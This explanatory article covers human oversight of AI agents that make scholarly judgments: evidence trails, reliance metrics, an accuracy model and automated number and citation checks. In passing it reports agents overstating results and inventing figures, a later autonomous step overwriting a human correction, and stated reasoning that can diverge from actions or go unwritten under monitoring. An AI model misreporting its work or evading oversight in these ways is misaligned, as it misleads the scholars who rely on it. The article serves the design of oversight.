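# Human oversight interfaces for AI decision support in scholarship

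## What does it mean to oversee an AI that helps with scholarly decisions?

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it, usually someone with the authority to change what it does or what happens as a result. Much of the writing on the subject concerns hospitals, hiring and autonomous vehicles, where a bad output can hurt somebody quickly. In scholarship, the damage happens more slowly, as other people build on a wrong figure or date in the literature.

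A scholarly decision is a judgment about evidence that a scholar puts on the record for others to rely on. Some examples:

- A team writing a systematic review (a study that finds, selects and combines all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance) decides whether a particular clinical trial meets its criteria.
- An economist reruns the authors' code on the authors' data and judges whether a published table reproduces.
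- A historian proposes a date for a damaged Latin inscription from its wording and its resemblance to other texts.
- A referee reads a manuscript and advises the editor to accept it, send it back or turn it down.

The answer is short in every case, and it rests on a lot of reading and computing that it does not show. An answer supplied by an AI system is usually called a verdict.

### How an agent reaches a verdict

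Many of the systems that now produce such verdicts are agents, which work in steps they choose themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other systems by whether the system or a human selects the next action. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests sent outside the model to, for example, search a database, read a file or run code. The model processes each result, then issues another request or stops.

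*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes a very small agent of this kind. It receives a scientific claim and can only search, read or finish. It may search once and open up to six documents. It must then finish with "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and cite sentences for its choice. Separate software checks that each cited sentence came from a document the agent had opened.

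An evidence trail is the record that links a verdict to the sources, passages, tool calls and computations behind it. A complete log of tool calls is a start, but it doesn't separate what influenced an answer from what supports it, a distinction Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. A search result can push an agent toward a conclusion without justifying it. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) say a scientist would want to learn from the trail where a result came from, what supports it, who or what accepted it, how anyone steered the search, and what the system discarded. In their example, an agent reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. In an ordinary log, the claim may be in one model output and the evidence may be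 a file path in another. If the trail stores the claim with the exact row and value it cites, a reviewer can go straight to the mismatch.

Automatic checks help here, within limits. The agent in *PathAnchor* (2026) can only search, trace and open records, and a program compares each of its citations with the records it opened. This catches invented sources, but not real sources that the agent has misunderstood. More generally, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) argue in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that a tool's guarantee covers only what it was given (a script, a formal theorem, a simulation), not whether that input matches the claim in the paper. For example, a statistics package will correctly report the result of a test even if the researcher chose the wrong one.

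### A misread number

Suppose a team is reviewing whether a drug lengthens the lives of people with advanced lung cancer. Its protocol asks for the hazard ratio among all patients as randomized. (A hazard ratio is roughly the death rate in the treated group divided by the death rate in the control group, so a figure below 1 favors the drug.) The team's agent finds a trial, compares it with the criteria and returns "include", which is right. Then it opens the results table, where two rows sit next to each other:

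| Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All randomized | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.04 |
| Completed treatment as planned | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.80 |

The agent copies 0.62.

Using the wrong row could change the review's conclusion. Suppose the other trials together give a hazard ratio of 0.95, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.09, and the team averages the logarithms of the hazard ratios, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error. With the correct row, the pooled hazard ratio is 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03), so the team has to leave open whether the drug has any effect. The wrong row changes the pooled ratio to 0.86 (0.77 to 0.97), and the team reports a benefit.

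This trial is invented, but the error is a known one. *meta-pipe* (2026), an account of an automated review pipeline, includes among its failures reading from the wrong table and confusing all randomized patients with those who followed the protocol. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the results of a real lung cancer trial in a single pass. Eight of the 12 table rows had at least one error, and in two subgroups the model swapped the median survival times of the treated and control patients. The same model got the whole table right when it worked in a group of agents that drafted values, reread the source and corrected them. (Three of the authors work for HopeAI, whose own model the study also tests.) The error rate therefore depends a good deal on how a team sets up the system,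 and it will probably keep falling. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found that two models of the time did moderately well on single facts but almost never linked variables, method and effect size correctly. They also found that small extraction errors grow when someone pools the results, which should still hold for newer models.

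People make these errors too, including the reviewers who check the agent. *EviSearch* (2026) cites a large audit of meta-analyses in which auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials.

### Inspecting, steering and overriding

An overseer of this agent can have the power to inspect, steer and override. Inspecting means seeing what the verdict is based on, in this case that 0.62 came from a particular row of a particular table. Steering means changing what the agent does while it is working, by editing its plan, queries or tools. For example, a reviewer might restrict it to figures for all randomized patients. Overriding means replacing or rejecting the verdict.

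A reviewer who can only override an AI's decisions has to guess which ones are wrong. Suppose the screen shows an incorrect entry, "include, hazard ratio 0.62", and a button for changing it. Nothing distinguishes this entry from the correct ones around it. The reviewer might reject it because the effect looks too large, but they would then also reject true effects that look too large, which can make the review worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human is in the loop only if they can see into it independently. Independence matters here because the agent's own explanation ("taken from the survival table") would be true but wouldn't help the reviewer find the error.

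A reviewer who has only the evidence can open the table and spot the wrong row at once, but the pipeline has already sent 0.62 to the pooling step and the reviewer can't call it back. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such a person a mere observer, who can watch a risk come true but do nothing about it. They also warn about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to do something but make no relevant difference, like a broken stop button. A comment field that no later step of the review uses would be another example.

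Steering alone has a different weakness, because a reviewer can type the instruction about randomized patients but can't check whether the AI followed it. Yin and colleagues list one such failure, in which a later autonomous step overwrites a human correction. A reviewer without access to the trail would never find out. A reviewer who can inspect and override but cannot steer will fix this one cell, then meet the same mistake in the next trial with a similar table.

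According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who steer an AI during a run can also contribute context, preferences and expertise, and adapt when their own requirements change. This is hard to do well by correcting the output afterward. Review teams probably need to steer more than most, since they often discover that a criterion was vague when they reach a trial that doesn't fit it neatly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers oversaw their agents at every stage: they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the output. Scholars may not divide their effort in the same way.

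Interface designers worked on these powers long before language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining automation with direct control by the user, so that either the user or the system could take the initiative. His test system, LookOut, scanned an email for a proposed meeting and filled in a calendar entry. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, and acted unasked only when acting had a higher expected value than doing nothing. His principles include providing easy ways to start and stop the automation and to refine what it produces. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 products. Eight of the 18 correspond to Horvitz's principles. The guidelines most relevant to oversight are to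 make the system easy to dismiss and correct, and to explain clearly why it did what it did.

This tradition mostly assumes that users will recognize a bad output on sight, as someone who agreed to meet on Tuesday would notice a calendar entry for Thursday. But a review team that asks an agent to find a hazard ratio does not already know the value, so it cannot spot a wrong one just by looking at the output.

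### When is oversight effective?

The most explicit answer comes from Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions obtain:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
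- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

Steering and overriding are forms of causal power. Inspection can provide epistemic access but doesn't guarantee it, since a reviewer who does not know why the two rows of the table differ can look at both and still pass 0.62. An interface can do less about self-control and fitting intentions, which depend on the person and the job. A reviewer on the four-hundredth trial of the week may have every button and link they need but no attention left. Sterz and colleagues also see a conflict when the overseer is the person using the system to get a job done. This is normal in scholarship, where the people checking the agent's extractions want the review finished.

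"Sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are vague terms, so the four conditions do not tell a review team how much access is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept this and say the vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combines the conditions with research on what makes work motivating, to try to make them more usable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than the person or system could alone.

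A reviewer could satisfy all four conditions reasonably well and still leave the review no more accurate than the agent would have made it, so whether oversight works has to be measured. When it doesn't work, the conditions suggest where to look for the cause. They also resemble the requirements in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which says that people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

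### What is different about scholarship

Experts disagree even over questions that look clerical. When three reviewers in the study by Ren and colleagues independently judged which of 2,245 registered lung cancer trials met a set of written criteria, their agreement was a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team had to discuss the disagreements to reach a reference answer. For older material there may be no agreed answer. Historians have long argued over the date of the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions, dated the text to two likely periods, with a smaller peak around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one at 10 to 20 CE, matching the two main hypotheses. A historian who overrides the larger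 peak may be correcting a mistake or taking a side, and without an agreed date nobody can tell which. The model's headline accuracy, within 13 years, is also measured against date ranges that historians supplied.

When a scholarly decision has a right answer, it can take years to establish. In 2023, the automated laboratory A-Lab was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. Yin and colleagues cite published disputes and corrections in this area that continued into 2026. A driver who takes over from an automated car soon learns whether that was wise, whereas a reviewer who changes an agent's 0.62 to 0.84 may never find out, and so gets little chance to learn when to distrust the agent.

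Scholarship makes up for some of this by letting outsiders check the work, so the evidence trail has to serve readers years later as well as the reviewer. Current practice is patchy. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Checking also relies on people working separately. In systematic reviews, two people usually extract the same data without seeing each other's entries, then settle their differences. *EviStreams* (2026) keeps this arrangement but shows both reviewers the AI's draft, and acknowledges that neither is blind to it. If both start from a form the AI has already filled in, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each extracted the data without it.

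*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami et al., 2026) traces the authority of a systematic review to a documented search, explicit criteria and a researcher who has read the evidence and taken responsibility for the claims. Language models can now write text that looks the same when none of this has happened, and a person who approves it without reading it only appears to oversee it. The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025), issued jointly by four of the main organizations for evidence synthesis, including Cochrane, makes the people who conduct a synthesis ultimately responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. It also calls for human oversight of the AI and for full reporting wherever the AI makes or suggests judgments.

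That rule is in some tension with the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. If an author's software never showed them which row the number came from, they will still have to answer to the journal for a pooled estimate of 0.86, but they were probably never in a position to oversee it.

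## How can one tell whether oversight has improved a decision?

When a reviewer corrects the agent's 0.62 to 0.84, oversight has improved one entry in one review. The same reviewer may also change an entry that was already right. Whether oversight helped overall depends on how often each happens, and on how well the agent or the reviewer would have done alone.

### Overreliance, underreliance and complementarity

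Overreliance means accepting an AI's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it. But a reviewer can also study a wrong verdict carefully and find it convincing.

Final answers don't fully reveal how someone relied on the AI. If a reviewer would have read 0.84 off the table anyway and the AI also offers 0.84, their agreement looks like sensible reliance, although the AI had no influence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments, 20 of which asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice and again afterward. The most informative cases are those where the person and the AI start out apart:

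| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two rates built from these counts. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance is how often they switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

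A reviewer who must answer before seeing the AI's advice does all the work that the AI should save, and may treat the advice differently after committing to an answer. Results from experiments that require this may not carry over to a reviewer who starts from the AI's draft.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Doing better than only one of them is easier, and people often mistake it for complementarity.

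### A model of overseen accuracy

A small model shows how these quantities fit together. Let

- *a* be the AI's accuracy,
- *d* the share of its errors that the expert notices,
- *r* the share of noticed errors that the expert puts right,
- *f* the share of correct verdicts that the expert wrongly overturns.

The AI gets a share *a* of the verdicts right, and the expert leaves 1 − *f* of those alone. Of the 1 − *a* that are wrong, the expert notices *d* and repairs *r* of what they notice. So

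overseen accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

Subtracting *a* gives the change due to oversight, (1 − *a*)*dr* − *af*. Oversight improves on the AI alone only when (1 − *a*)*dr* is greater than *af*.

If the expert rejects every error they notice, the overreliance rate is 1 − *d* and the underreliance rate is *f*. The model also needs *r* because people can reject a wrong figure but enter another wrong one, or make a correction that never reaches the later steps.

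Suppose an agent extracts 2,000 figures for a review, and the expert has *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.03:

| | AI accuracy 0.80 | AI accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 400 | 100 |
| Errors the expert notices | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the expert puts right | 160 | 40 |
| Correct figures the expert overturns | 48 | 57 |
| Overseen accuracy | 0.856 | 0.9415 |

With the same expert and interface, oversight adds 112 correct figures for the weaker AI but removes 17 for the stronger one, because the stronger AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. Oversight breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *a* = *dr*/(*dr* + *f*), here about 0.93. At an accuracy of 0.99, this expert could overturn only about 1 in 250 correct figures without making the results worse overall.

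Now suppose the expert would score 0.90 by extracting every figure personally. The same expert might still notice only half of the AI's errors, since checking a figure usually involves less work than finding it. Neither case is complementarity. With the weaker AI, the pair's 0.856 is higher than the AI's 0.80 but lower than the expert's 0.90. With the stronger AI, the pair's 0.9415 is higher than the expert's score, but accepting the AI's figures unchanged would have been better still. An experiment that omits one of the two baselines could report either case as a success.

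The model treats *d*, *r* and *f* as fixed, which they probably aren't. A stronger AI's remaining errors may be harder to notice, and people who rarely find an error may look less carefully. Both would lower *d*. But people may object less often to an AI that is usually right, which would lower *f*. So a trial that found a benefit with a 2024 model doesn't show whether the same interface helps with a model from late 2026, and a finding of harm might not transfer either.

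Small harms are also hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 5,200 verdicts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.9415 from 0.95 at the usual 5% significance level, even if it compared the same verdicts before and after checking. A trial with a few hundred would most likely show no significant difference.

### Noticing errors and being ready to object

In practice, *d* and *f* tend to rise and fall together, because a suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more correct answers. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analyzing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgments made on noisy evidence. Each verdict gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that it is wrong, and the reviewer objects when that impression passes some threshold. Wrong verdicts give a stronger impression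 on average, but the impressions from wrong and correct verdicts overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart these two groups of impressions are, and response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold.

Percent correct mixes up sensitivity, the ability to tell two cases apart, with a person's readiness to give one answer over the other. An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognize faces they saw earlier. One is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other is right about 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Their sensitivity is the same, but the second person's memory seems worse because they are readier to say "old".

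To calculate sensitivity, one converts each rate to its position on a standard normal curve (its *z*-score) and subtracts:

sensitivity = *z*(share of errors noticed) − *z*(share of correct verdicts overturned)

The expert in the model notices 50% and overturns 3%, which gives 0 − (−1.88) = 1.88. Suppose the same expert becomes more reluctant to object, with no change in sensitivity or in *r*:

| | Errors noticed | Correct verdicts overturned | Overseen accuracy, AI at 0.80 | Overseen accuracy, AI at 0.95 |
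|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 50% | 3% | 0.856 | 0.9415 |
| More reluctant | 24% | 0.5% | 0.835 | 0.955 |

With the stronger AI, the expert catches half as many errors, and the result is better than the AI's alone. So a low catch rate isn't always a sign of bad oversight, and the right threshold depends on how good the AI is. The reviewer has to know this roughly, which is difficult when models change every few months.

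An interface can change a reviewer's sensitivity to errors or their threshold for objecting. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires relevant cues to be available and the overseer to notice them and interpret them correctly. Showing which row of the table a figure came from should raise sensitivity. A banner warning that the AI makes mistakes may only lower the threshold, so that people object more often to right and wrong verdicts alike. An experiment must include both right and wrong verdicts to distinguish these effects, because if every verdict is wrong, a reviewer who objects to everything gets a perfect score.

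### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, which scholars usually shouldn't do. In a systematic review, for example, the team screens search results to decide which records are worth reading in full. Keeping an irrelevant record adds a few minutes of reading, but if the team discards a relevant one, probably nobody will look at it again, and the pooled result may be wrong.

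Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 100 belong in the review. One arrangement of people and AI misses 2 of them and keeps 300 irrelevant records, which makes it 94% accurate. Another misses 20 and keeps 50, which makes it 98.6% accurate even though it loses a fifth of the relevant studies. Excluding every record without reading any would be 98% accurate. With the first arrangement, the team has to read 250 more irrelevant records, which takes about 42 hours at ten minutes each, but most teams would probably accept that to keep 18 more studies. Reports on screening should therefore give the share of relevant studies found and the share of irrelevant ones removed as separate numbers.

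People checking "exclude" verdicts should object on slight suspicion, whereas people checking "include" verdicts can be more relaxed, because full reading gives them another chance to catch a mistake. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine, where a clinician who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, and concludes that designers should guard against overreliance first. That priority doesn't suit every task, because an expert who wrongly overturns "this table reproduces" may start a public dispute over a colleague's sound work.

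### What experiments have found on average

The main summary of the evidence in 2024 was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

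People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). So on average there was no complementarity. Which party was stronger made a large difference:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 |
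| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |

The last figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and isn't significantly different from zero, but it does differ significantly from the figure above it. Most scholarly judgments resemble the decision tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the model's terms, their *d* is higher and their *f* is lower. This favors expert oversight as long as the experts are better than the AI,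 which is becoming less common.

The results varied so much between experiments that −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular interface, and most of the AI was not generative. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update on generative AI in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents carry out the search, screening and extraction, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was the same, with people and AI together scoring *g* = 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure shrank to −0.20 when they excluded outlying experiments, but remained significant.

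Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. More than nine in ten therefore could not have detected the case in the model where an expert working with a 0.95 AI does better than their own 0.90 but worse than the AI alone. The update also illustrates the oversight problem it studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it sampled and 83% of the full-text ones, but there was no independent standard to compare with. The two syntheses share almost no studies, so it is reassuring that they agree on the direction.

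*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the original 74 studies and is somewhat more hopeful. Only 10 of the studies told participants the correct answer after each case. Where people received both the AI's explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse (−0.31). No study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. If feedback is what matters, scholarship has a problem, since reviewers seldom get any. A team could partly compensate by practicing on trials whose data others have already verified.

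People and AI systems more often do better together than alone when neither oversees the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which pooling the answers of people and AI systems was more accurate than relying on either group, because the two made different errors. Pooling requires separate judgments, which a reviewer who starts from the AI's answer no longer provides.

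### Why satisfaction, trust, time and clicks are poor substitutes

Decision quality is hard to measure, so researchers often report easier measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported rates of overreliance, but only 8 reported rates of underreliance. If an experiment counts only the AI errors that people accept, any interface that makes people suspicious will score well. The participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments, and 7 experiments used a simulated AI, so even the better measures provide little direct evidence about scholars.

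Users' satisfaction and stated trust can be misleading measures of whether oversight has improved a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs with a simulated AI's help. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and others showed meals it considered similar. Participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. Asking people to predict the AI's answer, another common shortcut, also gave different results from asking them to make the decision.

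In the more recent experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), ratings mostly matched behavior, but a gap in the other direction appeared when participants got no feedback. They could tell to some extent which assistants were worse, yet followed them as much as the better ones. A survey would therefore have overstated how well they chose which assistants to rely on.

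Review time is worth reporting beside accuracy, but it is ambiguous by itself, since a reviewer may finish faster because the evidence was easy to find or because they stopped looking at it. Clicks on sources are also ambiguous. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which listing sources was associated with less overreliance, although participants opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents. If so, an AI could mislead people by citing good journals for claims they don't support. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to research in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak.

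Any system can log the number of overrides, but that number doesn't show whether they improved the decisions. In the model, the expert overrides 107 of the stronger AI's 2,000 figures, and 57 of those overrides replace a correct figure. A manager who saw only the 5% override rate might take it as proof that someone was paying attention.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

All of these calculations require someone to know which verdicts were right. Where nobody does, researchers use substitutes.

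Experimenters can plant errors in the AI's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests making the advice better or worse to see how people's reliance on it changes. Planting errors gives a direct estimate of *d*, and of *f* if the experimenters leave enough correct verdicts in place. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes naturally. If there are too many, participants will also start looking for them, which they wouldn't do in ordinary work.

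Experimenters can avoid the first problem by using real errors that somebody has already found. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, gave teams published papers with coding errors that the organizers knew about but had not disclosed. A list of known errors is rarely complete, so experimenters have to check any new "error" that a participant reports before they count it as a false alarm. Historians could run a similar test on inscriptions that are dated with certainty because they name the consuls of the year. They would hide the names from both the AI and the expert. The results might not hold for inscriptions that never had such a clear clue to their date.

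A panel of experts is often the only available standard for judgments of quality. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had three reviewers independently grade AI-assisted research against a rubric fixed in advance, and the reviewers agreed with an average kappa of 0.67. That is enough agreement to detect large differences but probably not a change of one or two percentage points. If a panel is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who is always right will score 95%. The problem is worse if the panel and the AI make the same mistake, because the panel will then mark a correct override as an error. One precaution is to score everything against more than one standard. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of how specialists mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, scores people, AI and the two together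 against both the participants' consensus and the dataset's labels. If the ranking changes with the standard, the experiment hasn't shown which arrangement is best.

Researchers can also wait for corrections, retractions or new finds. These are independent of the original decision, but they take years, and by then the AI that gave the verdict is out of use. They are also selective, because scholars recheck results that are famous or surprising. An ordinary hazard ratio copied from the wrong row may count as correct forever because nobody had a reason to check it.

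## How can an interface show what an AI's answer rests on?

A reviewer who can see which row 0.62 came from has a reason to question it. Interfaces vary a lot in how much of this they show. Here are five kinds of evidence trail, from coarse to fine, with what each might display for the misread hazard ratio:

| Evidence trail | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| List of sources | The trial's title, authors and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) |
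| Link from claim to passage | "Completed treatment as planned, 0.62 (0.48 to 0.80)", highlighted on page 7 |
| Record of tool calls | Searched a trial database, opened the PDF, read page 7, wrote 0.62 to the data file |
| Dependency graph | Page 7 → 0.62 → pooled ratio of 0.86 → "the drug lengthens life" |
| Code that can run again | A script that takes 0.62 and the other trials' figures and returns 0.86 |

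### What each kind of trail exposes

A list of sources lets a reviewer catch an invented trial, a retracted one, or one that tested a different drug. In the example, the agent found the right trial, so its list is correct. To catch the misread row, the reviewer would have to open the paper and extract the figure again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

A link to a quoted passage takes the reviewer straight to the mistake if the quotation includes enough of the table. In *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, a model that sorts papers by topic must back each answer with a page number and an exact snippet of at most 25 words, or else answer "unknown". That is probably enough to check a topic, but the snippet from a table might be just "0.62 (0.48 to 0.80)", copied exactly from the right page without the row label that would reveal the error. An interface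 for systematic reviews should therefore show the row label, the column heading and the neighboring rows. Some claims need a link to something other than text. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that comments on unfinished papers, ties each comment to a sentence, an equation, a line of code or a web address.

Even a good link shows only the passage the agent chose. If the journal later corrected a table the agent quoted, the quotation would still match the old version.

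A record of tool calls covers more of the run. If the agent had read only the abstract, or had never opened the protocol that asks for all randomized patients, the reviewer could see that in the record. But both rows are on page 7, so the agent makes the same request to read that page whether it uses the right row or the wrong one. The choice between the rows happens inside the model and isn't recorded.

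The reviewer might look for that choice in the model's stated reasoning, the text it writes about what it is doing. The software around the model records each tool call as it happens, but the model composes its reasoning and can leave things out or get them wrong. It could write "I used the figure for all randomized patients" and then enter 0.62. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, likewise separates an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs) from its written chain of thought. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests without writing out any working. Those problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier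 models could solve this way. If an interface puts tool calls and reasoning in one timeline, it should mark which entries the software recorded and which the model wrote.

A dependency graph links each result to its inputs, so it is most useful after someone has found an error. When the reviewer changes the misread 0.62 to 0.84, the graph identifies everything that needs updating, including the pooled ratio and the sentence in the abstract. It also helps the reviewer decide where to look first. The pooled ratio is 0.86 with the misread trial and 0.95 without it, so this cell deserves more attention than most. But the graph correctly shows that 0.62 came from page 7 without showing that it is the wrong figure to take from that page. The graph will also lack an arrow for any sentence the agent wrote without using a recorded result.

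Runnable code lets a reader find mistakes in the calculation. Suppose the script weights each trial by the inverse of its standard error instead of the inverse of the standard error squared. A statistician who reads the script can see why the pooled ratio comes out as 0.82, but someone who only reruns it will get 0.82 again. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, mentions an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. About 85% were computationally reproducible, yet 26 contained substantive coding errors, so at least nine must have reproduced despite an error. Neither reading nor rerunning the code would reveal the misread row, because the script receives 0.62 as an input.

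More detail is not always better. For a misread table row, a link to the source passage is more useful than a full log or a working script, and it takes far less time to read. A team can show the row on the first screen and keep the complete record for later disputes.

### Checking numbers before a person looks

Software can compare some claims with their evidence before a reviewer sees them. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe a system of agents that takes a research idea, runs experiments and drafts a paper. It checks the numbers in its drafts as follows:

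1. As the experiments run, the system enters their results in a registry. This holds the mean and standard deviation for each experimental condition, and the measurement from each individual run.
2. Software builds the results tables from the registry and gives them to the agent that writes the paper. That agent can read the registry but cannot change it.
3. Once the draft exists, a verifier extracts every number from it and looks for a match under the same condition. One method's accuracy therefore can't pass as another's.
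4. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

The registry covers only what the system measured itself, so it wouldn't apply directly to a figure copied from someone else's trial. A review team could build a similar registry from the tables it extracts. If that registry held only the numbers, the verifier would accept 0.62 as the figure for all randomized patients, because 0.62 is in the table. If it stored each number with its row label, the verifier would reject that claim. Software would have to copy the labels directly from the table, since an agent that supplies both the number and the label can get both wrong together.

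Liu and colleagues tested the check's effect by removing it. They used GPT-5.3-codex on ten machine learning topics and kept the best of three attempts at each. With the check, 3 of the 10 papers scored high enough for acceptance. Without it, 5 did, but 3 of those 5 contained values that did not appear in any measurement record. Someone judging only the finished papers would have concluded that the check made the system worse.

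The check can also pass a useless paper. In one run, the system compared eight methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data. All eight came out with zero bias and zero variance. The experiment had failed, but the paper passed because the zeros were real logged measurements. A different automatic check had flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The system produced a usable comparison after receiving scripted human guidance to make sure the methods gave different outcomes.

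### Checking that citations exist

AutoResearchClaw checks each reference with four lookups. It tries to resolve the DOI in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and compares the title with those in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, allowing for small differences. It then looks up any arXiv identifier, and uses the academic search engine Semantic Scholar as a last resort. Finally, a language model judges whether the reference is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The system removes references labelled hallucinated before it finishes the draft.

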